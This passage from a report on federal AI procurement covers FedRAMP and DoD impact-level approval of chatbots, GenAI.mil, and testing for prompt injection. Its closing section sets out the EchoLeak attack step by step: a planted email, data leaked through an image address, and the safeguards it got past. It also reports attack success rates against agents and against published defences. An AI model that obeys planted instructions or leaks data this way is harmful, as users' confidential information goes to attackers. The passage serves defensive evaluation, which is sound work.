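ChatGPT was the first service to receive priority, on 2 September 2025, and OpenAI planned to complete a 20x Low authorisation by early November. FedRAMP's Marketplace lists ChatGPT as certified from 9 January 2026, about two months later than planned. A government shutdown that ended on 12 November interrupted some of FedRAMP's work and may explain part of the delay. OpenAI announced its Moderate authorisation on 27 April. It covers ChatGPT Enterprise, the finished chatbot, and the API Platform, which an agency would use to build its own application.

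OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes separate certified versions that lack some features of the commercial products. The web version supports only the ordinary chat mode. An agency should therefore run its pilot on the FedRAMP version, since features that impressed staff in the commercial product may be missing.

Google's Gemini for Government has two certifications, and the agency's choice between them affects what data it can use. Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview* lists the product under Google Cloud's Rev5 certification at Class D, and separately as a 20x Class B service certified on 21 January 2026. Google Cloud says the 20x certification covers "publicly releasable information with minimal sensitivity". That might suit version 1 of the benefits assistant, but version 2 would need a deployment under the Class D certification. Google also names FedRAMP itself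 as the independent assessor for the 20x certification. This means the provider doesn't pay its own examiner, but also that no second organisation checks FedRAMP's assessment for mistakes.

In November 2025, *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization* (Nazzaro, 2025) reported that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, was the second company to receive priority. FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* later listed it as certified at Class B from 1 February 2026. On 3 November 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity had since become the first company with a full 20x Class C certification. "Full" means that the certification follows the Consolidated Rules, while ChatGPT's Class C certification dates from the pilot.

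FedRAMP lists Anthropic's 20x application as "Not yet certified", with no class and no agency authorisations. Agencies can already use Anthropic's models in FedRAMP High environments through Claude for Government and the Amazon and Google clouds.

Will's count of 20x certifications in early November shows how new the full process is.

| Class | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|
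| A | 7 | None |
| B | None | 12 |
| C | 1 | About 14 |
| D | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process. FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. On 15 October, it published proposed requirements for cloud-hosted services in the pilot. For now, a provider that wants Class D has to use Rev5. This requirement would affect the benefits agency only if the agency gave version 2 the kind of files that would make it a high-impact system.

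### What a certification is worth as evidence

Certification is good evidence that a provider has documented its security, paid for an outside assessment and satisfied FedRAMP. It is weaker evidence that the service is secure, because the reviewers may have had doubts they could not resolve. In March 2026, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica documented such a case involving Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Office 365 for sensitive government work. GCC High is a different service from Azure OpenAI, so the findings do not show a fault in Microsoft's hosted models.

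Microsoft sought FedRAMP certification for GCC High through the agency path. The Justice Department approved the service in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data as it moved between servers, starting with email. Microsoft supplied a paper on its encryption strategy, but the reviewers found that it left out where encryption began and ended. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process in October 2023.

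A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team reviewed only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. The team's summary reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, largely because several agencies already depended on it. The approval came with conditions and a cover report warning of unknown risks, which an agency that checked only the Marketplace status could have missed.

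Microsoft had hired and paid two outside assessors, Coalfire and Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms also had doubts and privately admitted they could not get the information they needed. Kratos said it stood by its assessment and would never approve a product it could not fully examine. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. GSA said the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems getting information in a formal finding.

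Microsoft said it had provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the long dispute on the lack of a standard for the diagrams. But when ProPublica read him the team's findings, he called them "pretty damning". Lorimer (2026) responded publicly for Microsoft in *Built on Trust*, calling the reporting flawed without identifying a particular error. Lorimer described the review as exhaustive and pointed out that remediation plans are a normal part of an authorisation.

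GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High. It defended FedRAMP in general terms, saying the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. OMB's 2024 memorandum described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP would analyse and validate providers' claims. Many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, according to ProPublica, so if FedRAMP leaves the decision to them, there may be nobody who properly assesses whether a service is secure enough.

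Some of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and Microsoft disputes their account of its cooperation. The central finding is harder to dismiss because it rests on FedRAMP's internal documents as well as interviews. The case also shows that assessors can miss what a provider does not disclose. Microsoft's security plan for the Justice Department did not mention that engineers based in China helped maintain the service. Microsoft said it had told officials before 2020, but a department employee said they had learned of it from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

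### Whether 20x answers the criticism

20x would probably have prevented parts of the GCC High dispute. It specifies the outcomes providers must show, so the two sides would have had less reason to argue for years about a diagram. Repeated measurements should also reveal when a provider repairs flaws late, as the team found with GCC High. A 20x service needs no sponsor, so no agency has to approve it first and then press FedRAMP to agree.

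Agencies can still come to depend on a service before anyone has fully examined it. In a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP said products with pilot certifications had already seen "wide-scale usage across government", though it lacked the data to show this. When those services have to meet the full rules, FedRAMP may have to choose, as it did in 2024, between accepting incomplete evidence and disrupting agencies' work.

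Under 20x, providers still hire the firms that assess them, so assessors are no more independent than before. FedRAMP no longer requires a separate assessment report for certifications on the programme path, so the assessor's summaries go into a package that the provider maintains. The assessor must confirm that the provider has not changed the meaning of the summaries and is supposed to report disagreements plainly, which helps only if the firm is willing to upset a client.

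The provider also designs many of the automated checks. These can show that every storage disk is encrypted but miss unencrypted data moving between servers if nobody thought to test for it. Finding such gaps takes people who understand the system and have time to examine it critically. ProPublica reported that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, and former staff called the programme a rubber stamp. FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services, and with 2,000, each employee would be responsible for more than 80. GSA says oversight has become stronger, but it gave ProPublica no figures to support this.

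20x probably improves the evidence on routine matters such as accounts, patches and encryption settings, and it keeps that evidence more up to date. It does less to ensure that an outsider questions the design as a whole, which is where the review of GCC High failed. For the benefits assistant, the agency should therefore spend its limited review time on how the model service is built and how claimants' text moves through it. The choice between Rev5 and 20x makes little difference for the model's behaviour, because neither the Rev5 lists nor the 20x indicators require anyone to test it.

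### Reading a Marketplace entry

A Marketplace entry is short, and a buyer can easily misread it. This is how the main fields looked for ChatGPT.

| Field | ChatGPT's entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Ongoing Certification | The provider now reports regularly. "Initial Implementation" would mean it was still preparing |
| Status | FedRAMP Certified, as of 9 January 2026 | The service has a certification, but the date may be older than its present class |
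| Type | 20x Pilot | The provider earned it under the pilot, before the Consolidated Rules |
| Path | Program | No agency sponsored the application |
| Class | Class C (Moderate) | This describes the assurance information and is not a grade for the model |
| Authorizations | 1 | FedRAMP counts one agency approval, though actual use may be much wider |

The date is the easiest field to misread. ChatGPT's entry lists January 2026 alongside Class C, but FedRAMP granted the first pilot authorisations at that level in March. The January date almost certainly belongs to the earlier Low authorisation. In July 2026, FedRAMP added a certification history to each product page, which should help buyers match dates to authorisations. FedRAMP also began marking services that are in remediation or under a corrective action plan. Either mark is a reason to ask the provider what went wrong before signing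 a contract.

The buyer should then open the list of certified services, which since 10 November has included each service's description and availability date. The benefits agency would look for both the programming interface and the finished chatbot. It would then request the package and read the assessor's summaries, any cover report and the list of supported features. OpenAI keeps this material in an online portal, along with an explanation of which security tasks the customer is responsible for.

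A Marketplace entry for a service still under review proves very little. GCC High was listed as "in process" for years, and ProPublica described the listing as free advertising. Anthropic's current entry shows only that the company has started the certification process.

Finally, the product on the order form has to match the product in the entry. Anthropic says that AWS's certification for Claude models on Bedrock does not cover Claude Enterprise. An agency might assume that it does because Claude Enterprise is sold on the AWS Marketplace, Amazon's own online shop.

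## Meeting the Defense Department's impact levels

A certified model service must meet the Defense Department's own requirements for controls, staff and network connections before a military organisation can use it for anything above Impact Level 2 (IL2). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's network, writes these requirements and approves services that meet them.

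The requirements change often. In 2024, according to Schellman, DISA split its old guide into one for cloud providers and another for the military organisations that use them. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a compliance firm's summary, covers release V1R7, dated 30 June 2026. That release is newer than V1R6 of December 2025, which Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor's page from August, lists as current. In the table below, the V1R7 row comes from the InfusionPoints summary. The other figures come from DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), release V1R2 of 30 January 2025, and a provider should check them against the newest release.

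### The four levels

Impact levels 1 and 3 no longer exist because DISA merged them into levels 2 and 4. Most of the data at IL4 and IL5 is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to protect.

| | IL2 | IL4 | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Public information, and other unclassified information that would do limited harm if disclosed | CUI and other mission data | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Information classified up to Secret |
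| FedRAMP starting point | Moderate (roughly Class C) | Moderate or High | High (roughly Class D) | High |
| Added controls (FedRAMP+) | None | Military additions for moderate confidentiality and integrity | Military additions for high confidentiality and integrity, with more for national security systems | As for national security systems at IL5, plus a set for classified information |
| Separation from other tenants | Public cloud allowed | Strong virtual separation | Virtual between federal tenants, physical from all others (but V1R2 is inconsistent) | Dedicated infrastructure, with virtual separation between federal tenants |
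| Location | US jurisdiction, though copies of non-sensitive data may sit elsewhere | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction | US jurisdiction, in facilities approved for classified work |
| Provider staff with access | Any nationality | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons", such as permanent residents | Same as IL4 | US citizens |
| Minimum background check, V1R2 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customer data | Tier 3, or Tier 5 for roles with government-wide impact |
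| Minimum background check, V1R7 | No change reported | Tier 3 | Tier 3 | Tier 3, plus eligibility for classified access |
| Connection | Internet | Cloud access point | Cloud access point, and must work without the internet | Private links to the military's Secret network |

FedRAMP+ is DISA's name for the SP 800-53 controls and parameter values that it adds to a FedRAMP baseline. DISA adds them mainly because the military must rate its systems under a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, from the Committee on National Security Systems. DISA rates IL4 as MMx, meaning moderate confidentiality, moderate integrity and availability left unspecified. It rates IL5 and IL6 as HHx, meaning high confidentiality and integrity, again with availability unspecified. The customer has to set availability requirements in its contract, so a command that needs its chatbot during an emergency cannot rely on the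 impact level to ensure the chatbot is available.

If the military ran its own copy of the benefits assistant, version 1 would belong at IL2. V1R2 requires applications that provide published information to the public to use an IL2 service, partly to keep unnecessary traffic off the military network. Version 2 would need at least IL4 because it would hold CUI about named people. The responsible official could choose IL5 if the files needed more protection.

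### Staff vetting and cloud access points

V1R7's main changes concern the provider's staff. According to InfusionPoints, V1R7 treats everyone at the provider with access to the system as an administrator and requires at least a Tier 3 background investigation at IL4 and above. At a model host, these rules could cover the engineers on call for the inference service, outside contractors and anyone who reads flagged conversations. A company that relies on researchers abroad to diagnose its models' faults would need a separate support team for military customers.

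InfusionPoints supports the aim but wants the department to phase the change in, because providers do not control how fast the government completes investigations. In the meantime, it advises providers to record unvetted staff in their remediation plans and agree interim access with the authorising official. InfusionPoints sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in making them sound demanding, but its point about timing is reasonable.

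The concern about staff has a precedent, since Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain services for government customers. In March 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General began an audit that Congress had ordered, *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (2026), which covers contractors in "countries of concern".

At IL4 and IL5, traffic between a commercial cloud and NIPRNet, the military's main unclassified network, normally has to pass through a boundary cloud access point. Its firewalls and monitoring equipment let military users send requests and receive replies, but by default block connections that start on the cloud side. The access point is meant to protect the military network, and DISA warns that it does not protect the application in the cloud. If a planted document makes a chatbot give a harmful answer, the firewall is unlikely to block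 that answer because it arrives as a reply to a permitted request.

An IL5 service must also keep working for NIPRNet users if the department cuts that network off from the internet. A chatbot at IL5 can therefore offer web search, but it must still work without it.

Members of the public normally reach an IL4 or IL5 application through the military's internet gateways and then the access point. The department's chief information officer can waive that route for an application whose users are mostly outside NIPRNet. Version 2 of a military benefits assistant would be a good candidate for a waiver because veterans and families would sign in from home. The organisation running it would then have to provide its own protection between the application and the internet.

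### From choosing a level to the component's approval

DISA grants the provisional authorisation, and the military organisation that will use the service grants the ATO. V1R2 calls that organisation the mission owner. The mission owner belongs to a component, such as the Army or the Navy.

1. The mission owner rates its system under CNSSI 1253 and picks the impact level that fits the data. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025) also requires a business case, which must consider the cloud services that DISA itself offers.
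2. The provider supplies its FedRAMP package. At IL2 the extra work for the provider largely ends here, because the department accepts a Moderate or High service without a written provisional authorisation.
3. For the higher levels, a component sponsors the service. An independent assessor tests the FedRAMP+ controls, ideally during the FedRAMP assessment. If the assessor tests a service for the highest level the provider expects to need, approval at that level brings the lower ones automatically.
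4. DISA's cloud assessors review the results and write up the overall risk. They also consider matters outside the control list, such as whether the service could give an intruder a back door from the internet into NIPRNet. DISA's authorising official then decides whether to grant the provisional authorisation.
5. The component's authorising official reviews that evidence and the mission owner's own, and decides whether to issue an ATO.

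A provisional authorisation covers one service, not everything the provider sells. A company that builds a finished chatbot on an IL5 cloud inherits many of that cloud's controls but still needs a provisional authorisation for the chatbot. A command that writes its own application on the same cloud does not need one, because the command's ATO covers the application.

Impact-level evidence can be harder to get than a FedRAMP package. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* says that Google is not allowed to share its impact-level packages and that customers must get them from DISA. Mission owners should therefore ask DISA early, especially if they want to know how a particular model feature fits inside the approved boundary.

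Defense procurement rules normally require a provider to have its provisional authorization before it wins a contract. The department's chief information officer can waive this requirement, and a private service that runs in government facilities can get its authorization after the award but before anyone uses the service. Under the normal rule, a newcomer at IL6 needs cleared facilities to get the authorization but needs a classified contract to get its facilities cleared. Companies that already hold such contracts therefore have a large advantage.

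### Training, logs and abuse review

Under V1R2, the department owns whatever its users put into a cloud service or create there. A provider may use that data only as its contract specifies, and it must not "data mine" military files or communications for any other purpose. V1R2 does not apply this rule to chatbots specifically, but training a model on military prompts would fairly clearly be a separate use of the data, so the provider could do it only if the contract allowed it.

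The contract's wording therefore matters. According to Military Times, OpenAI says it does not use data from the military's chatbot platform to train or improve its "public or commercial models". Read literally, this would still allow OpenAI to train a model that only the government uses. There is no sign that OpenAI does this, but a contract could rule it out in one sentence.

Ownership of logs is less clear. V1R2 lets the provider keep ownership of the logs it creates for billing, capacity planning and detecting malicious activity, unless the contract changes that. A record that an account sent 900 words at noon is clearly one of these logs. But if the log includes the words themselves, it contains the department's data, and the provider presumably does not gain the right to reuse that text by copying it into a log. The contract should specify which logs may hold conversation text and for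 how long.

A provider that wants its staff to review flagged conversations for abuse needs a basis for that in the contract, and the reviewers must meet the citizenship and vetting rules for the impact level. An ordinary commercial review team spread over several countries could not do the work at IL4 or above. The provider could instead rely more on automatic filters, or the department could review the conversations itself.

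V1R2 also calls for the military customer to control the encryption keys for stored data. This limits what a dishonest employee or an intruder can read from a disk, but the inference service can still read live conversations because it needs unencrypted text to produce an answer.

The encryption keys are most useful after a data spill, when someone puts information into a system that isn't authorized to hold it. Suppose an officer pastes a Secret paragraph into an IL5 chatbot. If the service encrypts each conversation with its own key, the department can destroy that key and make every stored copy unreadable, including backups. If the provider had already trained a model on the conversation, destroying the key would not remove the paragraph from the model's weights.

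### Shared accelerators and weights

An accelerator, the kind of processor that runs language models, may process several customers' prompts at once with one copy of the weights. V1R2 counts servers, storage, networks and management systems as infrastructure, so its separation rules cover accelerators, though it sets no special rule for them.

Sharing a model's weights between customers is less risky than sharing the hardware that handles their prompts. The weights do not change while the model answers, so they retain nothing from one customer's question that another could find. The accelerator, however, holds prompts and the model's intermediate results in memory and sometimes in a cache. An IL4 provider must show that one customer cannot reach another's data on the same hardware, and that its monitoring detects attempts to do so. For a model host, convincing evidence would include tests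 of those caches as well as the disks.

DISA also wants to ensure that investigators who seize a commercial customer's data do not receive military data along with it. A provider that mixed different customers' conversations in one log would find that hard to guarantee.

V1R2 contradicts itself on how IL5 systems must be separated from other tenants. Its general section on separation says that logical separation (separation by software) can be enough at IL2, IL4 and IL5, but its IL5 section requires physical separation from tenants outside the federal government, with a note that the rule is under review. Under the stricter reading, a military prompt and a commercial one could never run on the same accelerator, and the host would need a second set of machines with its own copy of the weights.

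In practice, DISA has accepted separation by software from at least one large provider. Google Cloud has held an IL5 provisional authorisation since 2022, even though its government customers share its ordinary data centres. The authorisation covers Google's Gemini models, among other services. DISA might not accept the same design from a smaller provider. Knox Systems applies the physical-separation rule to IL2, although V1R2 allows an ordinary public cloud at that level.

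If the military trains a model further on its own documents, the model's weights may contain CUI. The host should therefore protect the weights as it would the documents and keep other customers from using the model.

### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's main chatbot platform, opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. The War Department (2025) said that all the platform's tools were certified for CUI and IL5. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both also at IL5. Lopez, in the Pentagon news article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, presents the additions as a way for users to get second and third opinions.

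When the platform launched, staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI" and a link. A senior Army official and colleagues wondered whether hackers had sent it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil much later than planned. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the deployment on 9 February. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported a new target of early July, which also slipped. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. ChatGPT Mil started with GPT-5.4 Terra, but DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* quotes a source who expected GPT-5.6 Terra soon.

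ChatGPT's FedRAMP certification is only Class C, roughly the old Moderate level, while V1R2 uses High as the starting point for IL5, so the certification alone cannot explain ChatGPT Mil's IL5 status. Under a separate route in V1R2, a military organisation pays for a full assessment of a service that meets a military need no other service can. If only the military will use the service, its package never appears in FedRAMP's catalogue. ChatGPT Mil may have reached IL5 through this route or a similar one.

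The three products differ in how they search for information. The department said Gemini uses Google Search to check its answers against the web, but Google's IL5 list includes Enterprise Web Grounding, not the Google Search feature that government customers may need to turn off. The department may have used a familiar name, but a mission owner should check which feature Gemini uses, because a search query could carry CUI outside the approved boundary. ChatGPT Mil has an "Offline Search capability" that gives citations, which fits more easily with the requirement that IL5 services work without the internet.

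### How many people use it

The published user counts measure different things. On 31 August the department reported more than 1.7 million unique users since launch. By 24 September it was reporting more than 2 million in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). The two new chatbots may explain part of the increase. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) gives a figure for the heaviest users. OpenAI's February announcement described the platform as "used by 3 million", but that is roughly the size of the workforce allowed to use it.

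All these users are service members, civilian employees or contractors. The department knows who they are and can discipline them for misuse. Under V1R2, military users at IL5 are also expected to sign in with a physical token. GenAI.mil is therefore good evidence that a government chatbot can serve a very large workforce, but weak evidence about a public chatbot such as the benefits assistant, whose users can stay anonymous.

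### The ban on personal and health data

Military Times reports that Navy guidance authorises GenAI.mil for CUI but prohibits using it with personally identifiable information or protected health information. This ban may not apply to the rest of the department.

The ban is stricter than IL5 requires. An IL5 service may hold CUI, which includes many kinds of personal and medical records. V1R2 warns in its section on IL4 that some CUI may need a further assessment, for example for privacy, and it provides for extra controls at both levels depending on the data. The reason for the ban may be that GenAI.mil has not completed that additional work, or it may be caution about letting millions of people paste medical records into a new tool.

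The ban is hard to reconcile with how the department wants people to use the platform. A January memorandum made GenAI.mil the Navy's required generative AI platform for CUI and gave commands until 30 April to move to it. A Navy personnel office therefore may not put individual service records into the platform it is required to use. The ban also makes routine tasks difficult. DefenseScoop's source suggested using ChatGPT Mil to fill in travel forms, but these usually need a traveller's name and contact details.

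The ban also depends heavily on users' judgement, because filters will miss much of what people describe in ordinary words. If a sample of conversations shows that people often ignore the ban, the command should obtain the privacy assessment or block the uses that cause the problem.

For the military copy of the benefits assistant, Version 2 needs a service whose own conditions of use allow personal case files. IL5 approval alone would not be enough, and the ATO should record that the service's conditions allow these files.

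### Models for classified work

GenAI.mil is not allowed to hold Secret information because all three of its products are approved only at IL5. According to Military Times, the department is separately developing and testing AI for classified networks and combat. Military Times also cites a Defense One report that neither Pentagon nor OpenAI officials intend to use the GenAI.mil models in combat. The department has published much less about which models run at IL6.

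Under V1R2, an IL6 service is a closed environment with its own processing, storage and management systems, so a model's host has to install the weights, the inference software and any safety filters inside it. The model cannot send suspicious prompts to the company's ordinary abuse team or search the public web. Only cleared US citizens may work on the system. Since the 2024 revision, the guide has also given the department the right to carry out penetration tests at IL6, as Schellman notes.

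This isolation protects secrets well, but it also makes it harder for the developer to observe the model. If a company discovered dangerous behaviour in its commercial model, only cleared staff working inside the isolated system could check the classified copy's conversations for the same problem.

### Why Claude is missing

Anthropic's Claude shows that security approval does not decide whether the military may buy a model. AWS announced in 2025 that two Claude models on its Bedrock service had approval at IL4 and IL5. When the department opened GenAI.mil that December, it said Claude would be among the models added later. But when it added ChatGPT and Grok, Claude was still not available on the platform.

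The reason was a dispute over contract terms. DefenseScoop reports that Anthropic wanted guarantees that the department would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The department insisted on the right to use what it bought for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems.

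The published account of the dispute behind that label concerns permitted uses, not a flaw in Claude or its hosting. A federal judge ruled in late August that the designation was unlawful. The ruling did not by itself put Claude on GenAI.mil, because the department still has to choose to buy a product and agree on terms with its maker.

A mission owner should therefore check procurement restrictions before spending months on an assessment, and keep checking them. The dispute also shows why it is useful to design an application so that its model can be replaced, although replacing the model means testing the application's behaviour again. The department says it wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on one.

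### Whether any level tests the model's behaviour

Moving from IL2 to IL6 brings tighter separation, more vetting and more SP 800-53 controls, but none of the four levels sets a standard for a model's answers, including their accuracy. A model that invents a regulation at IL2 could do the same at IL6, where fewer outsiders could notice the error.

The department blurred the distinction between security and reliability in its launch announcement. It said that certification for CUI and IL5 made the tools "secure for operational use", and then that web search made Gemini's outputs reliable. Web search may reduce invented facts, but an IL5 authorisation does not establish by how much.

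Some testing goes beyond the standard assessment. According to Military Times, a former defence official told Defense One that preparing a model for GenAI.mil involves security tests by DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The article does not describe the tests. Under V1R2, the NSA helps evaluate providers' encryption-key services. That evaluation takes at least three months, but it would not show whether a model follows instructions planted in a document.

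The department's evidence of success has the same limitation. It told Congress in May that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete exercise order in six weeks, a job that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The time saved is impressive, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the order contained.

The DoD CIO lists guidance specific to AI, the "AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide", separately from its material on cloud services. A mission owner can use the guide alongside the impact levels when preparing evidence for the ATO, the approval that covers the chatbot's task. For a chatbot that summarises maintenance manuals, that evidence should include how often it gets a torque setting or a safety warning wrong.

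## Testing for prompt injection, data leaks and wrong answers

The benefits assistant could meet every control in the Moderate baseline, run on a certified model and still leak a claimant's bank details or give an applicant the wrong deadline. Most of those controls apply to the accounts, networks and software around the model. To find out how the model responds to a particular sentence, the agency has to test it with that sentence, usually more than once.

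### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream, so the input checks that protect a database don't work for it. Patterns learned in training determine which parts the model follows, and an attacker can imitate the wording of a genuine instruction. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) treats this as the newest form of an old security problem, in which attackers hide commands in data. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the part of NIST that tests commercial models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, refers to it by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

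For generative AI, the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, by Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, covers attacks through suppliers, misuse, attacks on agents and two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the chatbot. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a document, email or web page that the model later reads while working for someone else.

The benefits assistant will probably see far more direct prompt injection attempts than indirect ones, but the indirect ones are more dangerous. A claimant who tricks version 2 into ignoring its system prompt still has only a claimant's permissions, as long as the application enforces them outside the model. If a caseworker asks the assistant to summarise a letter containing planted instructions, the model works with the caseworker's permissions, and the caseworker has no reason to suspect an attack.

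### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, shows how an indirect attack can defeat several safeguards in a row. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, the company that discovered the flaw, built a working attack and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from Aim's findings.

The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions worded like ordinary business text addressed to a person. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with the internal files. Its answer then included an image whose web address contained the confidential information. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

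The attack got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links and its browser rule allowing images only from approved addresses. It bypassed the browser rule by using a Microsoft service on the approved list, which fetched the attacker's address on Copilot's behalf. An agency that blocks images from unapproved addresses should therefore check whether any approved address will forward a request elsewhere.

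Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the EchoLeak attack to SP 800-53 controls, including input validation (SI-10), information flow (AC-4), least privilege (AC-6), boundary protection (SC-7) and audit record content (AU-3). All of these are already in the Moderate baseline, and adding more controls from the catalogue would not necessarily have prevented the attack. It would have succeeded even if an assessor had confirmed that the classifier, the link filter and the browser rule existed and worked on ordinary examples.

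### How often attacks succeed

CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted this kind of attack. For the test, CAISI used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, the agent had a legitimate task, such as handling email, and came across data containing a malicious instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out that instruction.

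The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to design attacks for this model. The new attacks worked 81% of the time on office tasks they had held back. They also worked in the simulated travel, messaging and banking environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system.

Repeating an attack also made it more likely to succeed. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% on one attempt and 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. Because a model's output varies, a single refusal is weak evidence that the same request will fail next time. CAISI also advised looking at each task separately, because an average gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files.

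Defences that look strong against a fixed list of attacks can fail when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against either prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

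| Type of defence | Example of the result |
|---|---|
| Extra wording around trusted or untrusted text | Two defences let through about 1% of the fixed attacks and over 95% of the adapted ones |
| Training the model on known attacks | One defence went from 2% to 96% |
| A separate detector that screens text | Adapted attacks beat three detectors over 90% of the time and a fourth 71% |
| A hidden test for signs of tampering | One defence failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

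One of the three detectors was Google's Model Armor, which Google lists as authorised at FedRAMP High. That authorisation covers the filter's security as a cloud service, so an authorised filter can still perform poorly against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Their attackers had advantages such as large computing budgets and, against the detectors, feedback on how suspicious each attempt looked. A real attacker would usually get less feedback, though anyone can attack a public chatbot without usage limits as many times as they like.

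The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. In one set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively broke every scenario. An agency that buys only an automated scan would therefore miss some attacks that people can find.

### Results from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses another competition, which Gray Swan, a security company, ran with several developers and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model take a harmful action and hide it from the user in the final reply. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus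 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. But the rates are averages over people of very different skill, and a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not reliably safer, and that attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones. An agency that chooses a cheaper model for version 1 should therefore test that model rather than rely on results for a larger one from the same company.

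Gray Swan repeated the competition several times in 2026, most recently in August. In July, Anthropic published results from a related benchmark in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests. The benchmark used 1,130 attacks from 28 new scenarios, selected because the attacks worked on several models.

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
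| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

These differences matter to agencies because the GPT-5.6 models became available in Azure Government in September. On a single attempt, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt against Sol had the same independent chance of success, attackers would succeed about 38% of the time within 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios, so an agency needs to know which of those scenarios resemble its own system.

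Anthropic tested its own product against competitors', which is a reason for caution, but it switched off its extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had theirs on. A more serious limitation is that the attacks were a fixed set not tailored to Opus 5.

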